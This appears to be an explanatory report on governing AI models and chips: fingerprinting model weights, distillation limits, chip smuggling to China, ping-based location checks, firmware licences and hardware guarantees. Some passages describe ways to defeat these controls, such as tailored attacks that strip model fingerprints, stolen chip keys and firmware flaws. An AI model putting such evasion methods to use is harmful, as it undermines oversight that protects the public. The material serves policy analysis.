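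If a company fails to report a fraction *α* of its traffic, the chance that inspectors miss this after asking *n* secret questions is (1 − *α*)ⁿ. A company that hides 1 per cent of its traffic has a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection after 100 questions and a 0.004 per cent chance after 1,000. This assumes that the company cannot recognise the inspectors' questions.

Cheng and colleagues added about 1,000 fingerprints to a model with 7 billion weights with almost no loss of accuracy. In models with up to 2,000 fingerprints, about half or more of the fingerprints survived ordinary further training. But inspectors can test only services they can reach, so someone who runs the model privately is unlikely to be caught. Presenting a fingerprint as proof also reveals it, and the company running the model can then block the question that triggers it. Cheng and colleagues call proving ownership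 without revealing the fingerprints an unsolved problem.

Someone who wants to remove a fingerprint can do more than ordinary further training. *CTCC* (2025) presents a fingerprint that depends on links between several turns of a conversation, and assumes that a thief may retrain the model, merge it with others, delete some of its units or filter the questions it receives. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tested attacks tailored to the weaknesses of existing fingerprints. The attacks defeated verification almost every time for most of the fingerprints, with minimal loss of quality in the model's ordinary answers. Fingerprints are therefore more likely to catch a careless company than one determined to hide a breach.

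### Authorised users can still make a copy

A locked model must still give authorised users good answers, and they can use those answers to distil a copy without the lock. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their locks do not prevent this, although they expect it to be expensive.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no version of OML can withstand an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. If the number of possible questions is finite, the adversary can ask them all, store the answers in a table, and use the table instead of the model.

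For a more realistic adversary, they show that about *C*(*d* + log(1/*δ*))/*ε*² answers to randomly chosen questions are enough to copy the model with an average error of at most *ε*. Here *d* measures the complexity of the type of model, *δ* is the chance that the copy's error exceeds *ε*, and *C* is a constant. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many answers. The formula assumes that the adversary can find the best-fitting model of the right type, which may be difficult in practice.

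An owner who wants to prevent copying must issue fewer tokens than this, but staying below the limit does not rule copying out. A copier may want only one of the model's skills, such as programming, and can start from a capable open-weight model rather than from scratch.

OML lets the owner count each user's questions, whereas under the hardware locks and AdaLoc an authorised machine can answer any number of questions without contacting anyone. But if OML's owner receives only hashes, it cannot look for the repeated or near-identical requests that hosted services use to detect distillers.

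## Checking where a chip is

A model locked to one chip still works if the chip is shipped to another country, so enforcing a limit on location requires a separate check of where the chip is. Governments usually apply such limits to chips, which, unlike model weights, cannot be copied. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. US officials can refuse to license a sale, but they have little reliable information about where chips go after they are sold.

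### How many chips reach China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That many chips would fill one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, stressed in an interview with Tavenner how uncertain such estimates are. Indictments and news reports have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those cases give a minimum. Researchers have to estimate how much smuggling nobody has detected. The true total is twice the known number if half of the smuggling is hidden, and ten times if 90 per cent is hidden.

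Other published figures measure different things. In 2025 the Financial Times put the value of banned Nvidia chips on the Chinese black market at $1 billion or more, according to Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025). In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The evidence covers purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already examining. The $4.6 billion is the size of the importer's business and does not show how many of its chips went on to China.

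In 2025 Nvidia maintained that building large data centres from stolen chips made no technical or economic sense, Marketplace reported. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced AI chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

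A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, then to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, blamed smuggling on "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. However, they must ask questions if a deal looks suspicious, and may not deliberately avoid finding out whether the chips will be diverted.

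Finding out where a chip is can be difficult. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had investigated its shipments to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Customers often leave servers in boxes for weeks or months before installing them, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The US Justice Department is also investigating.

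### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to respond to a landmark server, whose location is known. Signals take time to travel, so a fast enough response proves that the chip is nearby. A check has five steps.

1. The chip's manufacturer gives it a secret key and records the matching public key in a register.
2. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and notes the time. Because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance.
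3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server notes the time again and checks the signature against the register, to make sure that the reply came from this chip and not from another computer closer by.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. In a round trip of *T* milliseconds, a signal can therefore cover at most 200*T* km, half of it on the way out and half on the way back. The chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy

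*d* ≤ 100*T*

The measured time includes the moment the chip spends signing, so the real distance is always somewhat less than this maximum.

Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Singapore, and a regulator wants to check that they are not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 km of that server. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply.

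| Round trip to a server in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | No |
| 2 ms | 200 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Just possibly |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes |

The figure of 200 km applies to ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 km for each millisecond of round trip. The 2-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 300 km, and a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds.

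A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. Busy equipment or a roundabout cable route can make a chip in Singapore take 30 milliseconds to answer, which is also consistent with a chip in Shenzhen. Congestion only adds time, so the server can repeat the check and use the fastest reply. An owner can also delay replies on purpose, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass as one in Singapore. The regulator should therefore ask owners to prove that their chips are near a permitted place, instead of trying to prove that particular chips are in China.

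All of this assumes the chip's key stays secret. Someone who copied the key to an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer from there while the chip ran in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that a person with physical access may be able to extract such keys, and proposes identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead.

### How precise the check is

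With only one server, a regulator can establish the chip's maximum distance from that server but not its direction. The area within 200 km of Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the 2-millisecond reply rules out China but does not establish that the chip is in Singapore. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a regulator can work out the chip's likely position by comparing its distances from several landmark servers.

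An estimated position is easier to manipulate than a maximum distance. Internet traffic normally takes longer than the fibre speed suggests, so a system that estimates positions has to assume a typical delay. Suppose it assumes 50 km of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time. A reply after 26 milliseconds would then place the chip 1,300 km away, but a chip with a direct private cable could be twice as far. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warns that well-equipped adversaries could use such cables to get faster replies than a system expects.

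A regulator that relies only on maximum distances avoids this error, but needs more servers. Pingtan, an island off the coast of mainland China, is less than 200 km from Taipei, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Taipei would not prove that a chip was in Taiwan. A 1-millisecond reply would rule out Pingtan. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing landmark servers densely near places with a high risk of smuggling. The servers also need good protection, because someone who takes control of one can falsify its measurements.

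IAPS estimates that timing methods can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the conditions. A separate outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research with a median error of less than 100 km. Satellite navigation is usually precise to within 3 to 100 metres, but receivers often work badly inside data centres, and IAPS says equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals. A third approach locates a device from nearby phone masts, wifi networks or its network address. IAPS says this can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in cities, but considers it too easy to manipulate.

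An error of 100 km matters less for export rules than for most uses of location data. IAPS says that finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world still raises unsolved problems, but it thought a software-only check that a chip is not in a restricted country was feasible and worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It expected moderately and highly advanced adversaries to be able to manipulate the timing, but judged that adding a central register of chips would probably make large-scale cheating impractical for almost anyone except a state.

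### Chips that do not answer

A chip can respond to a location check only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check therefore gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers can most easily divert them. If a Singaporean buyer leaves servers in boxes for three months, as Huang says customers sometimes do, a timing check cannot distinguish them from servers already on their way to China.

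A smuggler can also stop a chip from responding after installing it. The landmark server cannot distinguish a working chip in Shenzhen that doesn't respond from one that is broken or switched off. A missing response is useful only if somebody knows which chips should respond and can question their owners. IAPS proposes a central register for this reason, as do Avellar and Grunewald. A rule would also have to set a deadline for newly sold chips to first report. Banks and government agencies that keep servers off the internet for security would need some other way to comply.

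Even if a check clearly shows that a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be, American officials cannot seize a server in Shenzhen, and somebody there may have been using the chip for weeks before it missed a check. But officials can look up who bought it, investigate that company and refuse it more chips. Feldgoise describes the benefits as leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, and says nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter. The threat of being refused more chips should work better against resellers who want to keep buying than against a front company that expects to make one large purchase and then disappear.

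### Inspections and other alternatives

In October 2026 Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a comparison of ways to check a chip's location. They considered five groups of methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite, network and ping-based methods. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others did not meet the security criterion, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

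The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, already uses physical inspections, but inspectors can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, an American server company, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the men had already shipped the real servers to China when inspectors came, and showed them non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers stuck on. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm.

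Requiring a signed reply would have exposed the dummy servers, because they have no key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then requiring a switched-on chip to prove its identity cryptographically. They also recommend that inspectors confirm beforehand who will meet them.

Video inspections are cheaper, but the owner could replace the live picture with one generated by AI. To make this harder, an auditor can ask for unexpected actions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Another option is to order the owner to bring randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to bring them back from another country first. If a company had diverted a tenth of its chips, 30 random requests would include at least one of the missing chips about 96 per cent of the time.

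Avellar and Grunewald think data centres could manage such requests because they already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. CSET's assessment of mail-in inspections, which appear to be much the same idea, was less favourable:

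| Method | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald | Met all four CSET criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Yes |
| Ping-based verification | High | Yes |
| Sending in chips on request | High | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two qualifying methods would find per dollar. Ping-based verification found at least as many as physical inspections in every scenario. This result is strong within the simulation, but it depends on any assumptions that all the scenarios share. Feldgoise also said that ping-based verification has serious limitations, and CSET recommends keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

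Checking locations with landmark servers costs less than sending inspectors, because an inspector has to travel to every site, whereas a server can check thousands of chips remotely. In 2024 IAPS expected a simple system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate higher costs of up to $1 million for the chips' built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Either amount is small compared with the profits of a large chip manufacturer.

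### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Location checks need chips that can prove their identity. Nvidia's H100 has a key suitable for this, and according to Avellar and Grunewald, someone has built a basic prototype of ping-based verification for it. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The company reportedly planned to introduce it on its Blackwell chips.

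In 2025 Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, a free and optional monitoring tool. It shows a company where its chips are, whether they are working properly, and whether they pass a cryptographic integrity check. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that its products were still where they should be.

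According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years, and customers who volunteered for monitoring are unlikely to be the ones diverting chips. The new requirement should bring in some less willing customers, but it covers only neoclouds, not universities or manufacturers that buy servers for their own use.

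Nvidia's requirement is also a commercial condition with no legal force of its own. If a customer removes the software, Nvidia can refuse to sell it more chips, as it did with Megaspeed. That threat is serious for a company that depends on Nvidia's next product, but it means almost nothing to a smuggler's customer in China who bought through four intermediaries. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it sold every diverted chip. Huang wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Fleet Intelligence helps to detect and prevent smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

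### Is a tracking requirement feasible?

Critics have argued that a legal requirement to track chips would not work. In a 2025 Tech Policy Press article, *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Joseph Hoefer calls real-time tracking "simply not feasible at scale" because it would require vast infrastructure and reliable cooperation between countries. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

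Nvidia seems to have been more optimistic in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". MIT Technology Review published his account in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions.

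Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as workable, but Nvidia's product is evidence for his view. Nvidia already monitors 100,000 chips and is about to require monitoring from customers around the world, so it cannot easily argue that the basic technology is infeasible. However, Fleet Intelligence has mostly monitored customers who wanted it, and it is harder to check a chip's location when the owner is trying to deceive the system. The association's word "untested" is still fair for that case.

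Hoefer's objection about infrastructure is weaker for export rules, which do not require anyone to track a chip continuously. A check every few days would show whether an installed chip was still in the right region.

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that required tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. A foreign government might, for example, prefer a slightly slower chip from another country to one that reports its location to an American company. A timing check alone discloses very little, since the reply contains no information about the customer's data or programs. But the buyer has to trust that the software does nothing else, and a wider monitoring tool such as Fleet Intelligence collects more than location.

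### The Chip Security Act

The bill the industry association opposed, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department one year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips exported to, or transferred within or between, foreign countries. The mechanism must let officials reliably check whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

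The bill allows alternatives to ping-based verification, including facility inspections and written declarations by companies, according to Newsroom America. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one of the options is enough and that the Commerce Department decides which. The Act's effect depends heavily on that decision, because a company willing to smuggle chips will also be willing to sign a false declaration, but it cannot fake a timely signed reply without the chip's key.

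Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also criticises the wording on inspections. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a company might have time to hide evidence before inspectors arrive. The Super Micro case makes this a practical concern, because filling a room with replica servers takes preparation. She also thinks the deadlines are too long, although the department may act before they expire.

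By early December 2026 the Act had not become law, but its chances had improved. It was one of three chip-export bills that negotiators were considering adding to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Senator Tim Scott, the last person whose approval the plan needed, agreed on 3 December to attach all three. Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The combined text was due within days, and negotiators could still change the committee's options and deadlines.

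The law would not fix the shortage of enforcement staff. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, according to Avellar and Grunewald, though the Trump administration has asked Congress to give it $450 million for the 2027 financial year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes cracking down on smuggling as almost impossible with the bureau's current resources. Ping-based checks could help officials choose which sites to inspect, but they will achieve little if nobody has time to question the owners of chips that don't respond.

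### Which model and which customer

A location check doesn't show which model a chip is running, because the signed reply is the same whether the chip is running a permitted model, a stolen one or none. To find out, a regulator would need other evidence, such as an attestation of the software or a comparison of the model's answers with those of a trusted copy. A developer that wants to keep its model in one country could in principle make its key server require both an attestation and a quick reply to a nearby landmark server.

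A location check also can't show who is using the chip. Hoefer notes that a server in Singapore might be working for an American company or for an intermediary with ties to China. A developer in Shanghai can rent that server over the internet and train a model on it while every chip stays where its export licence requires. According to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Scott referred at the December hearing to reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Better tracking could make remote use more common, because developers have more reason to rent chips when smuggling them is riskier.

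The Commerce Department responded in November 2026 with a legal rule that increases scrutiny of AI chip sales to third-party data centres abroad, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A licence requirement lets officials ask who will own and use the chips before they are exported, and refuse the sale if the answer is unsatisfactory.

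After the chips arrive, the restriction depends on the data centre's operator, which has to find out who its customers are and who owns them. It can use the same documents and company registers that AI developers use to check their customers, but it faces the same risk that an approved customer resells its access. Avellar and Grunewald rate stricter customer checks and independent audits of those checks as moderately effective. They give the same rating to audits of how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each customer, which would be new and would require access to the cloud company's records. They rate comparing a customer's stated purpose with its normal line of business as weak. A real pharmaceutical company, for example, could say it was studying proteins and then train something else.

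Nvidia said it would apply the new rules worldwide and asked Congress to write them into law, which would presumably make them harder to challenge in court. Some of its partners had concerns. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the rules could lead people to vilify a whole region.

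IAPS hoped in 2024 that location checks would reduce the need for country-wide licence requirements, since buyers could prove their chips had not moved. So far the United States has extended licensing to more countries while Nvidia has expanded its tracking. Rudometkin said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers in Malaysia get their chips approved.

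## Chips that need permission to run

A location check can show that a chip is missing, but the chip still works for whoever has it. Some researchers therefore want chips that stop, slow down or limit themselves unless an authority has approved their use. Most of these designs have not been built.

Most designs let a chip run only while it keeps receiving permission, so it stops if none arrives. They work this way because a regulator can't rely on sending the chip an order to switch off. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

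### A licence for a fixed amount of work

In offline licensing, a chip does a fixed amount of work and then needs a new signed licence to continue. This licence is a small file, unrelated to export licences or model licences. Researchers at RAND and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, proposed the idea. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the chip's firmware, its built-in software. The scheme has five steps.

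1. The regulator writes a licence that names one chip and gives it an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps). It numbers the licence and signs it with a secret key.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip does not need an internet connection, so the owner of an isolated data centre could request licences by email.
3. The firmware checks the signature, and checks that the licence names this chip. The licence number must also be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
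4. If the licence passes, the firmware permanently records its number, so that nobody can use it twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it gets another licence.

An allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes RAND's version, in which the chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the licence expires, so a job that normally takes a day would take more than three months. Intel's On Demand service already does something similar for commercial reasons, selling customers licences to unlock features already built into their processors.

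A meter could also count arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy use. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim is only to switch the chip on or off. O'Gara and colleagues note that measuring several quantities at once would make it harder to tamper with the meter unnoticed.

Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features this needs, including a check that rejects altered or outdated firmware. In 2024 Petrie thought a chip maker could introduce the scheme within a year, even on chips it had already sold. How much permanent memory the chip has left for recording used licences is uncertain. If it can record only 100, each licence has to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years, and a thief could use a stolen chip for up to 18 days. Owners might also save up licences, so Petrie suggests that before issuing more,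 regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

Physical attacks could defeat firmware licensing, though Petrie expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A flaw in an official firmware release would be easier to use, because anyone who had not updated past that release could exploit it indefinitely. Nvidia's mining limiter failed after a comparable mistake. Firmware licensing is therefore most likely to work against resellers and ordinary companies. A smuggler would have to keep deceiving the regulator to get renewals, and the regulator could stop issuing them once an inspection found chips missing.

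### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware lock depends on a few components, and breaking one of them may be enough to defeat it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block performs a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its own allowance runs out. An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control.

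Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so old licences are useless. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in the circuit. The authority keeps the signing key, so the block contains no secret for an attacker to extract, unlike a chip that signs attestations.

The blocks would take up little space. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie also considers a system of a million chips with a thousand blocks each, where every block needs two licences a day. This would require about 23,000 signatures a second, which ordinary servers could handle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes 40,000 transistors as a tight budget. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against power measurements and deliberate voltage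 faults takes considerable extra space.

Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Resisting a state that attacks its chips openly is a more ambitious aim. A threshold of 10,000 chips makes sense for limiting training, which takes many thousands of chips. But someone with stolen weights may need only one server with eight chips to run the model. An attack that is too laborious to repeat 10,000 times could still be worthwhile for eight chips, so the design would probably restrict training better than deployment.

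### Limits on connecting chips

RAND's "fixed set" limits which chips can work together. The manufacturer assembles a group of chips, called a pod, that exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Training a leading model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so the limit should keep people from combining pods for that purpose. One proposal, from a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, compared with up to 900 gigabytes per second between H100s in a server.

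O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip would check the identity of the chips it connects to, and a regulator could raise or lower the number allowed. Operators of large clusters regularly have to replace faulty chips, which would probably be easier with this cap than with a fixed set of chips.

Fast links within a pod already exist, but no existing chip enforces a limit on links outside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls such chips speculative but says limits on the surrounding network equipment could come fairly soon. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they expect minor changes to existing technology to be enough if inspectors can visit and monitor the data centre.

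O'Gara and colleagues warn that a fixed set could fail if someone tampers with only a few devices and uses them to connect several pods, whereas getting around most other mechanisms would require tampering with every chip. Training methods are also changing. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. One such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. A link of 1 gigabyte per second can carry about 2.3 terabytes in that time, so the proposed limit would hardly have affected the project.

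A fixed set of chips restricts deployment even less. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips with enough bandwidth to the outside to send a model's answers as text, but not enough for training. The pod's owner could run any model that fits in the chips' memory. If each chip has 80 gigabytes, as many H100s do, the pod could hold ten copies of a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight.

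### Chips that stop in the wrong place

A chip could also disable itself unless it can confirm that it is in a permitted area. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the chip contacts a trusted landmark server, measures the delay and switches to a restricted mode if the server is too far away. A smuggler can ignore ordinary location checks by keeping the chip offline, but a chip with this lock would stop working if it couldn't reach a landmark.

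Mistakes would be more serious with a location lock, however. If congestion delayed a chip's reply, the lock could shut down a lawful data centre, whereas after an ordinary check an official can ask the owner what happened.

The timing method works in prototype, but a manufacturer would still have to add the part that disables the chip and protect that part from the owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* places remote disabling at the research stage. A lock built from today's components would probably hinder smugglers without a laboratory, but not a state that can tamper with the chips.

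### A second processor that checks the rules

Offline licences and location locks each enforce one kind of rule. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would let regulators change the rules without replacing the chip. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), set the goal that nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without making the chip permanently unusable.

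In a design by Petrie and colleagues, the AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler computer called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can block any that break a set of rules. It can also encrypt results and sign statements about how the chip produced them. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also blow tiny fuses that destroy the AI chip. The guarantee processor might need a firmware update every three months and would block the AI chip if none arrived.

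One rule could require a licence for very large training runs. Another, which Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, would let a model leave the device only in encrypted form, and only for use on other approved devices with particular safeguards running. A developer can already attach similar conditions to the key that decrypts its weights, but an owner who attacks the hardware may be able to get around them. The sealed enclosure is meant to withstand such attacks, even by a state.

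Some of the components exist. Nvidia's confidential computing provides encryption and attestation, and engineers could adapt open-source security processors such as OpenTitan. But according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the guarantee processor must get reliable measurements from the AI chip, work fast enough to check them and survive attacks that get through the enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says nobody has published an estimate of how much passing all the chip's data through a second processor would slow it down.

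Estimates of the development time vary with the level of protection. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect very strong physical security to take several years, and say that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that verification of AI in data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort and install purpose-built hardware, but that detailed checks on mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

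### What a chip can tell about a model

A chip multiplies the same kinds of grids of numbers whether it is running Llama, a stolen copy of Claude or a program that predicts the weather, so the arithmetic doesn't show which model is running or what the user is using it for. Offline licences avoid this problem by restricting all use of the chip, but enforcing a rule about a particular model requires further evidence of what the chip is running.

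*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power consumption, network traffic and how heavily a job uses the chip's processing units. Cloud companies already collect some of this data for billing, so the cost should be low. The classifiers were 95 per cent accurate across ten model designs. At that rate they would misjudge about 500 of every 10,000 jobs, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to work poorly against a state that wants to hide something, though temporary access to the state's code would help.

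An inspector can learn less from electricity use. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation can draw power in much the same way, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training by its power use.

An inspector can instead ask a data centre to account for all its computing time. Suppose a centre has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspector can verify jobs that used 700,000 of those hours, a forbidden training run that needs 50,000 cannot have taken place there. To verify a job, the inspector might repeat parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. But a small deployment could still go unnoticed. Eight chips running a forbidden model all month use 5,760 chip-hours, which would fit within the 20,000 unverified hours.

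None of these methods identifies the model. The inference verification that Rinberg and colleagues tested comes closer, but it checks answers against a trusted copy of known weights, so it cannot identify an unknown model.

A FlexHEG could run only approved models, so it would not need to recognise forbidden ones. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign popular models and other common programs as safe, so that most chips used for inference would not need an operating licence. If a chip ran only these programs, controlling the chip would amount to controlling the model. But users would have to wait for approval before running anything new, and the authority could approve a model whose dangers become clear only later. The chip also could not determine what an approved model was being used for.

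### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on computing power. Its ratings for enforcement differ clearly between legal and administrative controls, many of which governments and companies already use, and controls inside the chip.

| Enforcement mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refusing or closing accounts | Usable now |
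| Export controls on chips | Usable now |
| Legal duties to report large training runs | Usable now |
| Restrictions on chipmaking equipment | Usable now |
| Network limits outside the chip | Near-term |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Needs research |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Needs research, and politically speculative |
| Network limits inside the chip | Speculative |

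The ratings rely on published work, so they could miss a company's private prototypes. They also conflict with Petrie's 2024 estimate that firmware licensing was less than a year away. Both could be right, because a basic version for cooperative owners is much easier to build than one that withstands an attacker with physical access.

In the taxonomy, the goal against a state is to make chips that reveal tampering rather than chips that are impossible to break. A state laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands of them would be impractical. The more serious danger is that a state inserts a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

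### Backdoors and kill switches

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers. He cited as a warning the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave officials a way to decrypt calls, and researchers found flaws in it.

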